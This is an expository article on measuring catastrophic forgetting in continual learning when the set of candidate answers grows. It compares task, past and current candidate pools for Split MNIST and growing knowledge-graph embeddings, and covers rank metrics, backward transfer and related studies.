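# Measuring forgetting when a model's pool of candidate answers keeps growing

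## How memory of old material is tested in a model that keeps learning

Continual learning means training a machine-learning model on data that arrives in steps, without retraining it from scratch on everything at each step. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns something new tends to lose what it learned before, quickly and sometimes almost completely. Researchers measure this forgetting by testing the network on old material after each new step.

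Many of these models answer by choosing from a list, such as the classes a classifier can assign, the entities in a knowledge base, or the documents in a search index. The list usually grows along with the training data, so anyone testing a model on old material has to choose between the list that existed when the model learned the material and the current one. The same model can get quite different scores on the two tests, and the usual formulas for forgetting don't show which list was used.

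A network forgets because training on a new task moves its parameters toward values that suit that task, and these are probably not the values that suited the old one. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out for older tasks. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen found otherwise. They taught a small network the sums that add one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and the same sums reversed), then the sums that add two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. They called the effect "catastrophic" because people forget much less than this. The network doesn't forget for lack of room, since it can learn both tasks when they are mixed together in training. Companies today mostly avoid forgetting this way, by periodically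 retraining the whole network on all the data, despite the cost of the computing.

### Split MNIST in three settings

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST, a popular toy problem, divides it into five steps of two digits each, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, up to 8 and 9. In each step the network trains only on images of that step's two digits. Suppose that after the fifth step, a tester shows the network an image of a 1. The correct answer depends on the setting, and van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning*.

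In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the network that the image comes from the first step, so the network only has to choose between 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the tester doesn't identify the step, but the possible answers are the same in every step, such as even or odd, so a 1 and a 3 belong to the same class. In class-incremental learning, the tester also doesn't identify the step, and the network has to choose among all ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues compare task-incremental learning to learning several musical instruments, where the player always knows which instrument they are playing, and domain-incremental learning to learning to drive in different weather.

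Task-incremental and class-incremental tests differ in which output units are active. The network computes a raw score z for each digit and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of digit o is e^(z_o) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all active units j, and an inactive unit gets probability zero. A task-incremental test activates only the two units for the image's own step, while a class-incremental test activates the units for every digit seen so far. In their class-incremental runs, van de Ven and colleagues kept all ten units active from the start, including those for digits the network had not yet seen, and found that this made little difference.

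The settings differ greatly in difficulty. On Split MNIST, networks with no protection against forgetting reached a final accuracy of 84% in the task-incremental setting, 60% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting, so the gaps do not come from the test alone.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call a test multi-head if the step is known and single-head if it is not. They consider the single-head test more practical, because the multi-head test needs an extra signal indicating which labels the network should consider. If a step introduces only one class, for example, naming the step gives away the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, likewise treat task-incremental learning as an easier special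 case, with the same training and a less demanding test. Van de Ven and colleagues partly disagree that it is easy. If the task is always known, keeping a separate small network for each task prevents any forgetting, so the challenge is to do better than that by sharing what the tasks have in common, which most of the methods they compared failed to do.

### Embedding models, which rank their answers

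A classifier has one output unit per class. A model that works with thousands or millions of possible answers usually represents each candidate by an embedding instead, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space, and computes the candidate's score from those numbers.

The standard example is a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). No such database is complete, and link prediction is the task of predicting the missing facts. The tester hides the head or tail of a known fact to make a query such as (Paris, capital of, ?), and the model scores the entities that might fill the blank.

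*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, a model that scores candidate answers by adding vectors. Each entity and each relation has a vector. If the triple (h, r, t) is true, h + r should be close to t, so candidates closer to h + r score higher. In a made-up two-dimensional example, Paris is at (1, 4) and the relation "capital of" is (3, −1), which add up to (4, 3). If France is at (4.1, 3) and Germany at (4, 3.5), France is 0.1 away and Germany 0.5, so France ranks higher. Models in use have many more dimensions, such as 200, but the arithmetic is the same.

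Training puts the vectors in the right places by comparison. For every true triple, Bordes and colleagues make a corrupted one by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity. The loss for the pair is

max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′)),

where d is the distance, the primes mark the corrupted triple and γ is a fixed margin. The loss falls to zero once the true triple fits better than the corrupted one by at least γ. Nothing in it requires France to sit at any particular spot. France only has to be nearer than the alternatives.

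The rank of the right answer is 1 plus the number of candidates that score above it. Bordes and colleagues computed it by trying every entity in the database in place of the hidden one, first for the head and then for the tail. Some queries have several right answers. For example, many countries fit (?, located in, Europe), and it would be odd to penalise a model for ranking Spain above France when France is the hidden answer. Bordes and colleagues therefore removed all other answers known to be true from the list, a procedure called filtering that has since become routine. On a sample of the Freebase database with 14,951 entities, the right answer was among TransE's first ten in 34.9% of cases without filtering and 47.1% with it. The vectors were the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the list of candidates.

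Two scores summarize the ranks. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all test queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. Hits@k is the share of test queries whose right answer ranks among the first k. If three queries put the right answer at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53, while Hits@3 is two thirds and Hits@10 is 1. The MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 10 to 11 lowers it by less than 0.01. One new candidate at the top of the list can therefore lower the MRR more than dozens further down.

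### The three candidate pools

Wikidata, a knowledge graph, grew from 40 million entities in 2018 to 90 million in 2021, according to *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Pons, Escolano and colleagues, 2026). Researchers studying forgetting describe this kind of growth as a series of snapshots, each recording the graph after one step. Each new snapshot adds facts and usually entities. A new entity also becomes a candidate answer to old queries, just as the digit 7 becomes a possible answer for an image of a 1.

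A model's candidate pool is the set of answers it has to choose from or rank. M(t, i, P) is the model's score after step t on the test items of step i, with P as the candidate pool. A full description of a test result needs all three values. The score can be accuracy, MRR or Hits@k. For an item from step i, there are three natural choices of P.

The task pool holds only the candidates introduced in step i, when the model learned the item. The past pool holds all candidates that existed at that point, from steps 1 to i. The current pool holds all candidates that exist now, from steps 1 to t. It therefore also includes the newcomers, the candidates added after the model learned the item.

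The table below gives the sizes for an item from step 3 after the model has finished step 5. Its last column uses ENTITY, one of four growing graphs that Cui, Wang and colleagues built from Freebase data in *Lifelong Embedding Learning and Transfer for Growing Knowledge Graphs* (2022).

| Pool | Split MNIST, image of a 4 or a 5 | ENTITY, fact from snapshot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | 4 and 5 | 2,458 entities |
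| Past pool | 0 to 5 | 8,275 entities |
| Current pool | 0 to 9 | 14,541 entities |

Strict task-incremental testing of a classifier uses the task pool, and class-incremental testing uses the current pool. Tests on growing knowledge graphs usually use the past pool instead. Cui and colleagues rank the answers to the test facts of snapshot i against all entities seen up to snapshot i, even after the model has trained on later snapshots. Pons and colleagues find the same practice in most later work on continual embedding of knowledge graphs. They describe it as resembling task-incremental testing, which also excludes entities added later, but it is harder because the model must still tell the entities of snapshot 3, for example, from those of snapshots 1 and 2.

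Graph researchers did not adopt the task pool because a new fact often connects entities that have long been in the graph, whereas a digit belongs to exactly one step. In RELATION, another of the four graphs, snapshot 3 adds 66,136 facts but only 411 entities, so a pool of those 411 would lack the right answer to a great many of the queries.

*Matched Excess-Outranker Regularization for Candidate-Set Interference in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Ren, Gao and Jiang, 2026) uses another variant, an "old universe" of the entities that existed just before the latest update. For a fact from snapshot 1 and a model at snapshot 5, this pool contains the entities of snapshots 1 to 4, so it is larger than the past pool and smaller than the current one. Figures for "old candidates" in different papers may therefore be based on different candidate lists.

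### Backward transfer and forgetting

The most widely used measures go back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After every step they test the model on every task and enter the results in a table R, where R(t, i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task t. With T tasks in all, backward transfer is

BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1.

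Backward transfer is the average change in a model's score on a task between the point right after learning it and the end of training. A negative value means forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who introduced the measure, also proposed a method that keeps some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the error on them. On rotated MNIST digits, this method reached +0.05 after one pass through the data, which means that learning later tasks improved scores on earlier ones on average.

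Chaudhry and colleagues replaced the starting point. Their forgetting measure takes, for each old task, the best score the model had at any earlier stage and subtracts the final score:

F = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [max R(t, i) − R(T, i)], with the maximum over all t before T.

Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the first task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three. Forgetting (F) is the highest earlier accuracy minus the final one, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Backward transfer (BWT) is the final accuracy minus the first one, 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so it doesn't depend on the rise and fall in between. Less forgetting means a lower F and a higher BWT.

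Neither formula includes the candidate pool, P. R has one index for the test items and one for the stage of training, so the reader has to look for P elsewhere. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's set-up, P is the task pool, because the network receives the task's identity at test time and, on CIFAR-100 (a set of photographs in 100 classes), has a separate final layer for each task of five classes. Chaudhry and colleagues state beside their formula that the accuracy may come from either a multi-head or a single-head test. Cui and colleagues use the backward transfer formula with MRR in place of accuracy and specify the past pool in a separate sentence. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) still defines both measures on a score with the same two indices. Pons and colleagues have proposed an adapted measure for knowledge graphs.

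The missing symbol matters because the same formula can give very different numbers. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports backward transfer on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 for replay, which mixes a stored sample of old data into later training. The result is −45.35 percentage points under class-incremental testing and −3.54 under task-incremental testing.

Writing the pools out shows where such a gap can arise. With the past pool, each term of the backward transfer formula is

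M(T, i, past) − M(i, i, past),

and both scores come from the same list of candidates. With the current pool it becomes

M(T, i, current) − M(i, i, current),

and the list has grown between the two tests. In Split MNIST the network's first score on 0 and 1 comes from a choice between two digits and its last from a choice among ten. The maximum in Chaudhry and colleagues' measure makes this more pronounced, because the best earlier score will tend to come from an early stage, when there were few candidates.

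At the moment of learning, though, the past pool and the current pool are the same set, so M(i, i, past) equals M(i, i, current). The two versions of backward transfer therefore have the same starting score, and they differ only by the average of M(T, i, current) − M(T, i, past). Both of these scores come from the same checkpoint answering the same items. This simplification doesn't work for the task pool, because its starting score already comes from a smaller list at every step after the first.

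## Why leaving out newer candidates can only raise the score

If the model scores each candidate independently of the others, a counting argument shows that M(T, i, current) − M(T, i, past) is never positive. Backward transfer is therefore no higher with the current pool than with the past pool, so leaving newer candidates out of a test can raise the model's score but never lower it.

### The rank identity

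The candidates that score above the right answer in the current pool are either old candidates or newcomers. Counting the two groups separately gives the identity that Ren and colleagues state:

current rank = old rank + number of newcomers that score above the right answer.

An answer's rank in the larger pool is its rank in the smaller pool plus the number of newcomers ranked above it. That number can't be negative, so the answer never moves up when the pool grows. In the earlier TransE example, France ranked first at a distance of 0.1 from the point (4, 3). If a later snapshot adds Belgium and training puts it at (4, 3.05), Belgium is 0.05 away and France drops to second place, although neither France nor Paris has moved.

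Both ranks come from the current model, so the identity holds even if training has moved the old vectors. If Germany now lies closer than France, the rank among the old candidates is already 2, and adding Belgium makes it 3.

Accuracy (which is the same as Hits@1), MRR and Hits@k all stay the same or fall when a rank gets worse. Averaging over the test items therefore gives

M(t, i, past) ≥ M(t, i, current).

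Pons and colleagues state more generally that testing against the entities of an earlier snapshot never gives a lower score than testing against those of a later one.

The condition for the two sides to be equal depends on the score. The MRR is equal only if no newcomer scores above the right answer on any test item. Hits@k is equal as long as no newcomer pushes a right answer out of the first k places. Accuracy is equal if the newcomers outrank the right answer only on items that the model already got wrong. A model that has lost all its old knowledge therefore has no gap in accuracy, because it already gets every old item wrong. For this reason, Ren and colleagues warn that a small gap isn't evidence of a useful model. In their replay runs on the ENTITY graph, the gap was large: the MRR on old facts was 0.1199 against the old entities and 0.0830 against all current ones.

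### Five queries

The table follows five made-up test queries through one expansion of the pool.

| Query | Old rank | Newcomers above the answer | Current rank | Loss in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 |

The MRR falls from 0.56 to 0.435, Hits@1 from 0.4 to 0.2 and Hits@10 from 1.0 to 0.8. Hits@3 stays at 0.6, although three of the five answers dropped in rank.

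Fourteen newcomers rank above an answer somewhere in the table, and the single one on query 2 causes 80% of the loss in MRR. In general, n newcomers above an answer with old rank r lower its reciprocal rank by

1/r − 1/(r + n) = n / (r(r + n)).

An answer in tenth place has a reciprocal rank of 0.1, so it can't lose more than 0.1 however many newcomers are added. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) describes the MRR as a softer version of Hits@k. Hits@k doesn't distinguish rank k + 1 from a rank far below it, so query 5 would have lowered Hits@10 by the same amount if its answer had fallen only to rank 11. The mean rank gives every place equal weight. It rises from 3.8 to 6.6 here, and the increase of 2.8 is the average number of newcomers ranked above an answer.

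The inequality applies to each model separately, so which of two models scores higher can depend on the pool. Suppose a second model has ranks of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 10 in the past pool on the same queries, and no newer candidate outranks any of its correct answers. Its MRR is 0.46 with either pool, which is lower than the first model's score on the past pool (0.56) but higher than its score on the current one (0.435).

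### How small risks add up

Even if each new candidate is unlikely to outrank the right answer, adding many of them can make it likely that at least one does. If each of m new candidates outranks the right answer with probability p, independently of the others, a right answer that was in first place stays there with probability (1 − p)^m.

ENTITY grows from 2,909 entities to 14,541 over its five snapshots, so a fact from the first snapshot ends up competing with 11,632 newcomers. If p is 1 in 10,000, the correct answer has about a 31% chance of staying first. On average only 1.16 newcomers rank above it, so it almost certainly stays in the top ten, and its expected reciprocal rank is about 0.59. The newcomers therefore lower Hits@1 by more than two thirds, MRR by about two fifths, and Hits@10 by almost nothing. These results depend heavily on p. The chance of staying first is 89% if p is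 1 in 100,000, but less than 0.001% if p is 1 in 1,000.

In practice, new candidates aren't independent, and they don't affect all queries equally. New films compete with the answers to queries about films, but hardly at all with the answers to queries about capitals. For the same average p, this unevenness makes the total loss smaller, as the next formula shows.

### Accuracy as the number of classes grows

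*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) derives how a classifier's accuracy depends on the number of classes. Suppose a model must match a photograph of a face to one of k people. Let U be the chance that a randomly chosen wrong person scores below the right one for this photograph. The other k − 1 people are random draws, so the right person outscores them all with probability U^(k−1). The expected accuracy is the average of U^(k−1) over all photographs.

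If U equals 1 − p for every item, this is the survival formula again. With k = 2, it is the average of U, which is the accuracy in a choice between two candidates. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, showed that the same quantity underlies a 2008 method by Kay and colleagues for predicting how well they could tell from a brain scan which of many images a person was looking at.

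Two made-up models show why accuracy falls more slowly when U varies. Model A has a U of 0.99 on every item. Model B has a U of 1 on 90% of the items and 0.9 on the rest, so its average is also 0.99.

| Wrong classes | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 90% |

Model B loses its hard items early, and no rival can beat the items that remain. Model A has no such safe items, so it loses another 1% of its remaining items with each additional class. Raising to a power is a convex function, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. A tester who measures 99% in a two-way choice and computes 0.99^100 will therefore underestimate the accuracy of most real models.

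A fixed model's accuracy on smaller sets of classes can be calculated without a new test. Suppose the model ranks the right class second among ten, so it gets the ten-way choice wrong. If it had to choose between the right class and one of the other nine picked at random, it would be right in 8 cases out of 9. With four random others, it would be right in 5 out of 9. Zheng and colleagues use this count to get the average accuracy for every smaller number of classes from a single set of rankings.

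Predicting accuracy for more classes is harder, because the tester has to estimate U for each item from a limited number of rivals. An image whose right class beat all 99 known rivals has an observed U of 1, which would imply that it never fails. On photographs of 1,672 people, Zheng and colleagues predicted the accuracy from a sample of 400 people with a typical error of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for one version of Kay and colleagues' older method. With a sample of 100 people, the errors were 11.3 and 5.3 points. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained a small neural network to estimate U instead. Its errors were 18% lower than the Zheng method's when predicting from 10 to 100 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs, but Kay and colleagues' method still did better on faces.

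How steeply accuracy falls also differs a lot between classifiers. Zheng and colleagues tested three on characters of the Telugu script. As the number of characters rose from 100 to 400, a deep network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.6%, while a linear support-vector machine's fell from 75.8% to 54.5%. They trained the classifiers for each number of characters, so training accounts for some of this difference.

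The formula assumes that the added classes are drawn at random from the same population as the original ones. A growing pool often violates this assumption, because a new snapshot may cover a new subject and training may treat late candidates differently from early ones. The rank identity doesn't need this assumption and holds for each query, whatever candidates are added.

### When the inequality holds

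The comparison has to use the same model and the same test items, and both pools have to contain the right answer. A model retrained with more data may well do better on the current pool than its predecessor did on the past pool, which doesn't contradict the claim that leaving out newer candidates can only raise the score.

Both tests also need the same rule for ties. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, examined the code behind many published results and found four rules. The optimistic rule places the right answer ahead of all candidates with the same score, and the pessimistic rule places it behind them. The realistic rule takes the mean of those two ranks, and under the non-deterministic rule the rank depends on the sorting algorithm. Suppose the right answer ties with three old candidates and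 one newcomer beats it. Its pessimistic rank in the past pool is 4 and its optimistic rank in the current pool is 2, so a tester who switched rules would see an improvement. Under the realistic rule, used throughout, the inequality holds, and a newcomer that ties with the answer adds half a place. The optimistic rule can hide the effect of newcomers. If a model gives every candidate the same score, every answer ranks first regardless of the pool's size.

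The filter that removes other correct answers has to stay the same too. Suppose the query is (?, located in, Europe) and the hidden answer is France. Norway is in the graph from the start, but its location only arrives in snapshot 4. A filter based on the facts of snapshot 1 leaves Norway in the list, while one based on the current facts removes it. If Norway scores above France, updating the filter can improve France's rank even as the pool grows. Ren and colleagues avoid this by applying one filter to both pools. No filter can remove a correct answer that nobody has recorded, and Hoyt and colleagues point out that in most knowledge graphs a missing fact may still be true. Some newcomers that push an old answer down may therefore be correct themselves.

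The score has to depend on the rank alone. Berrendorf and colleagues proposed an index that also takes the size of the pool into account:

1 − (mean rank − 1) / (expected mean rank − 1),

where the expected mean rank is that of a random ordering, (N + 1)/2 for N candidates. Suppose the pool in the five-query example grew from 100 to 1,000 candidates. The mean rank worsened from 3.8 to 6.6, but the index rises from 0.94 to 0.99, because random guessing got worse much faster. Hoyt and colleagues constructed the same kind of correction for the MRR and Hits@k. These indices are useful for comparing datasets of different sizes, but they measure the distance from chance, and someone who searches the current pool gets the ranks as they are.

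Finally, a candidate's score must not depend on which other candidates are in the pool. TransE meets this condition, since the distance from h + r to France doesn't involve Belgium. So does a classifier with fixed weights, since activating more output units lowers its probabilities but doesn't change their order. Search engines that weight words by their rarity in the whole collection don't meet it, and neither do language models given the list of options in their prompt.

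### Models that read the list of options

A language model that gets the options in its prompt processes all of them before it answers, so adding an option can change how it rates the others. This can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property in choice theory that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options. The inequality requires only the weaker condition that adding options doesn't change which of the two is more probable.

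In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. One of their datasets, BANKING77, contains messages to a bank that fall into 77 kinds of request. For each message, they offered the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. Even when the third option was an unrelated news topic that received about 0.1% of the probability, Jev's first choice changed on 5.6% of the messages, compared with 1% between identical calls. If each option had a fixed score, a third option could take first place itself but couldn't make the model switch between the other two.

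Some of these switches went toward the right answer. Adding an option that resembled the wrong label drew probability away from that label and raised the odds of the right label against it by about 10%. Across the datasets, accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, so gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In the experiment with 64 options, accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 85.4% with two, a rise too small to mean much. The near absence of any loss is notable, but the strongest wrong label was on the list from the start, so the later ones had less room to lower accuracy.

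Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two smaller models on the messages where both original labels had a real chance. Kev-4B scores each option separately, while Qwen3.5-4B-Base has all the options in its prompt.

| Model | Typical change in log-odds from one added option | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01 to 0.03 | 74.7% | 59.2% |
| Jev | 0.20 to 0.56 | 72.9% | 67.8% |
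| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70 to 1.10 | 54.9% | 51.0% |

A change of 0.7 in the log-odds doubles or halves the odds of the right label against its rival. Kev-4B, the only model that meets the condition, also lost the most accuracy.

Removing an option can, just as oddly, lower the share of one that remains. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a language model answering a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the option "not at all important", which had received very little probability, might lower the share for "very important" from 84% to 75%. If the scores of the remaining options had stayed fixed, their shares could only have gone up.

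Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied how longer lists affect Laya, a small model that processes the text and all options in one pass. Each longer list contained the shorter ones. As the list grew, the right answer's lead over any one fixed rival widened. Accuracy still fell, but more slowly than it would with interchangeable rivals. With interchangeable rivals, the odds of a right answer would be inversely proportional to the number of rivals, whereas Laya's odds were inversely proportional to that number raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. If a model is right 95% of the time with two options, interchangeable rivals would lower its accuracy to 63% with twelve options, while a power of 0.75 would lower it to 76%. Part of the reason is that some rivals are much easier to confuse with the answer than others, as with the varying U. On a mixed list of 35 labels, the power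 rule overestimated accuracy, and a version of Laya that Khan and colleagues had trained further reached 54%, not the 64% they had predicted.

Khan and colleagues also had Laya compare the right answer with each rival separately. With fixed scores, an answer wins on the full list exactly when it beats every rival one on one. On lists of 24 options, the further-trained version broke this rule in 14% of the tests. In roughly 9%, it chose the right answer from the full list even though that answer had lost to at least one rival one on one. In roughly 5%, the right answer beat every rival one on one but wasn't chosen from the full list. In the 9%, the model did better with the larger pool, which the inequality rules out for fixed scores.

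If a model scores each candidate independently of the others, one run covers both pools. Deleting the newer candidates from the current ranking gives the correct answer's rank in the older pool. A model that takes the whole list of candidates as input needs a second run with the shorter list.

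## Knowledge graph embeddings: separating changed vectors from new competitors

Pons and colleagues trained TransE in eleven ways on eight growing graphs and ranked each model's answers against both the past pool and the current pool. On the graphs that gain many entities, competition from the new entities lowered a model's MRR by up to about a quarter. Several methods that had seemed to beat retraining from scratch fell behind it when these entities were included. Comparing the two scores also let them separate errors caused by changes in old vectors from errors caused by new competitors.

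### Two ways to lose a correct answer

In the earlier TransE example, the query (Paris, capital of, ?) leads to the point (4, 3), with France 0.1 away and Germany 0.5 away. Suppose the model now trains on a new snapshot.

Training may move the old vectors, which is called representation drift. If France ends up at (4.6, 3) and Germany at (4, 3.2), Germany is closer and ranks first. A new fact such as (France, located in, Europe) can improve the vector for France, but the same update can disturb the model's predictions of other facts that depend on that vector.

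Training may also leave every old vector unchanged but add a new one that outranks the correct answer, as it did with Belgium in the earlier example. Suppose the snapshot introduces Rome and Italy, and training places Rome at (0.95, 4), close to Paris because both are capitals. The fact (Rome, capital of, Italy) fits best when Italy sits at Rome + capital of, which is (3.95, 3). That is 0.05 from Paris + capital of, so the model fits the new fact perfectly but now ranks Italy above France as the country whose capital is Paris. Pons and colleagues call this entity interference.

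Ordinary continual training does little to stop new entities from outranking old answers. After the first snapshot, TransE trains only on true triples from the new data, comparing them with corrupted ones. It may compare (Rome, capital of, Italy) with (Rome, capital of, France), but never (Paris, capital of, France) with (Paris, capital of, Italy), because the true Paris triple is in the old data. Joint retraining, which trains one model on all the data at once, sometimes does make the Paris comparison.

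Similar entities also belong close together in a good embedding. In Pons and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the ENTITY graph, the entities of the second snapshot cover the same regions as those of the first. A method that pushed all new entities into an empty part of the space would avoid interference, but it would lose what they have in common with the old ones.

### Which entities earlier papers ranked

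The test that Cui and colleagues introduced can detect drift but not interference, because it uses the past pool. In the example, it would still rank France first after Italy had taken its place. Pons and colleagues list seven methods whose papers, up to 2025, typically test this way: LKGE (proposed by Cui and colleagues), incDE, FastKGE, FMR, ETT-CKGE, SAGE and DebiasedKGE.

Papers from 2026 are harder to classify. *Multi-Faceted Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding for Semantic-Aware Link Prediction* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that evaluation at a given snapshot uses all entities observed up to that snapshot. This could mean the current pool, if the snapshot is the one the model has just learned, or the past pool, if it is the one the test fact came from. *Learning to Evolve* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the head or tail entity but does not specify which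 entities are tried as replacements.

The scores both papers list for older methods are more informative. Here they are for ENTITY, next to the two scores that Pons and colleagues got by rerunning the methods.

| Method | MRR listed by Qi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues | Pons and colleagues, past pool | Pons and colleagues, current pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.185 |
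| LKGE | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0.185 |
| FastKGE | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.179 |
| incDE | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.186 |

The listed scores match those for the past pool and are at least 0.04 higher than those for the current pool. If either paper tested its own method on the current pool, its table mixes two tests and puts the new method at a disadvantage. The simpler explanation is that both papers still use the past pool throughout.

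The choice matters because the margins between methods are small. On ENTITY, Qi and colleagues' method scores 0.261, 0.008 more than incDE, and Li and colleagues' method, BAKE, scores 0.287, compared with 0.280 for SAGE. In tests by Pons and colleagues on the same graph, adding new candidates to the pool lowered the specialised methods' scores by between 0.043 and 0.067, so the order of the newest methods could easily change.

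The same uncertainty affects graphs whose entities also have pictures and descriptions. *When Modalities Remember* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as ranking the right answer above all other candidate entities. The definition doesn't specify which snapshot those candidates come from. The paper reports a backward transfer of −0.068 on a graph that grows from 4,494 to 12,842 entities. If the candidates came only from the past pool, that figure would measure drift alone.

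### Eight versions of one graph

Pons and colleagues used eight datasets made by splitting one graph, FB15K-237, into stages in different ways. FB15K-237 is a standard test set drawn from the Freebase database. All eight datasets end with the same 14,541 entities and 237 relations.

Cui and colleagues built each of their four graphs by starting from ten random facts and repeatedly adding facts that contained at least one entity already in the graph. For ENTITY, they ended a snapshot each time the number of entities had grown by another fifth of the total, then added all remaining facts among the entities they had. They built RELATION and FACT the same way, but counted relations and facts, respectively, instead of entities. In HYBRID, the size of each snapshot is partly random, which makes the growth uneven.

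*Towards Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding via Incremental Distillation* (Liu et al., 2024) introduced incDE and three more datasets. The number of new facts per snapshot stays about the same in GraphEqual, doubles each time in GraphHigher and halves each time in GraphLower. The last dataset, PS-CKGE, has three snapshots instead of five and tests changes in the graph's structure.

The table sorts the datasets by how much their entity count grows. It also shows the drop in overall MRR from the past pool to the current pool, for incDE and for joint retraining.

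| Dataset | Entities, first to last snapshot | Growth | Fall in MRR, incDE | Fall in MRR, joint retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CKGE | 13,530 to 14,541 | 7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| RELATION | 11,560 to 14,541 | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FACT | 10,513 to 14,541 | 38% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| HYBRID | 8,628 to 14,541 | 69% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| GraphLower | 7,505 to 14,541 | 94% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| ENTITY | 2,909 to 14,541 | 400% | 26.5% | 11.0% |
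| GraphEqual | 2,908 to 14,541 | 400% | 20.9% | 9.0% |
| GraphHigher | 900 to 14,541 | 1,516% | 18.0% | 10.0% |

More growth generally means a larger fall, but GraphHigher, which grows the most by far, doesn't have the largest fall. The overall MRR weights each snapshot by its number of test facts, and the last snapshot holds 52% of those facts in GraphHigher but only 15% in ENTITY. Facts in the last snapshot have no newcomers, so their scores are the same with either pool.

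The number of newcomers doesn't explain the losses either. Averaged over the facts of all snapshots, an item faces about 1,500 newcomers in RELATION and about 1,950 in HYBRID. These numbers are fairly close, yet incDE loses nothing on RELATION and 17.4% on HYBRID. RELATION grows by adding new kinds of relation, so perhaps its newcomers are mostly entities that don't resemble the answers to older queries. New films, for example, would not compete with countries as answers.

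The eight datasets are therefore less independent than they look, and other graphs may behave differently. Wikidata grew 125% between 2018 and 2021, which is between the growth of GraphLower and that of ENTITY.

### Methods that protect old vectors

Two of the eleven training methods, joint retraining and finetuning, are reference points. Finetuning continues from the existing vectors and trains only on the new facts, without protecting the old ones.

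Two more are general methods for continual learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each number in the model matters for the old data and penalises changes to the important ones. EMR is a form of replay with a store of 5,000 old facts. Cui and colleagues point out that this helps little in a graph because most of the model's numbers belong to individual entities, and 5,000 facts can't cover them all.

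The other seven were designed for growing graphs. LKGE adds three things to finetuning. It gives a new entity a starting position calculated from its facts. If a new entity e appears in the fact (e, r, o), the position that fits is o − r, and LKGE averages these positions over all the entity's facts. During training, it also pulls each vector toward the position that its neighbours in the graph imply. Finally, it penalises movement of old vectors by the squared distance from their old position, multiplied by the weight

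1 − (number of new facts about the entity) / (number of all facts about it so far).

For example, if 90 of the 100 facts about France are old, the weight is 0.9 and the vector for France can hardly move. If only 10 are old, the weight is 0.1 and the new facts mostly determine its position.

incDE first sorts the new facts by their distance from the existing graph. Facts among known entities come first, followed by those with one new entity, and so on outwards. It trains on them layer by layer and uses distillation, in which the vectors from one layer guide those of the next, to preserve what the model has learned. It also keeps the old vectors fixed for the first part of training, while the new ones are still poor, and then lets all of them move together.

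*Fast and Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding via Incremental LoRA* introduced FastKGE, which permanently freezes the old vectors and represents new entities with small additional matrices. This prevents drift, but new facts can't update the vectors of old entities.

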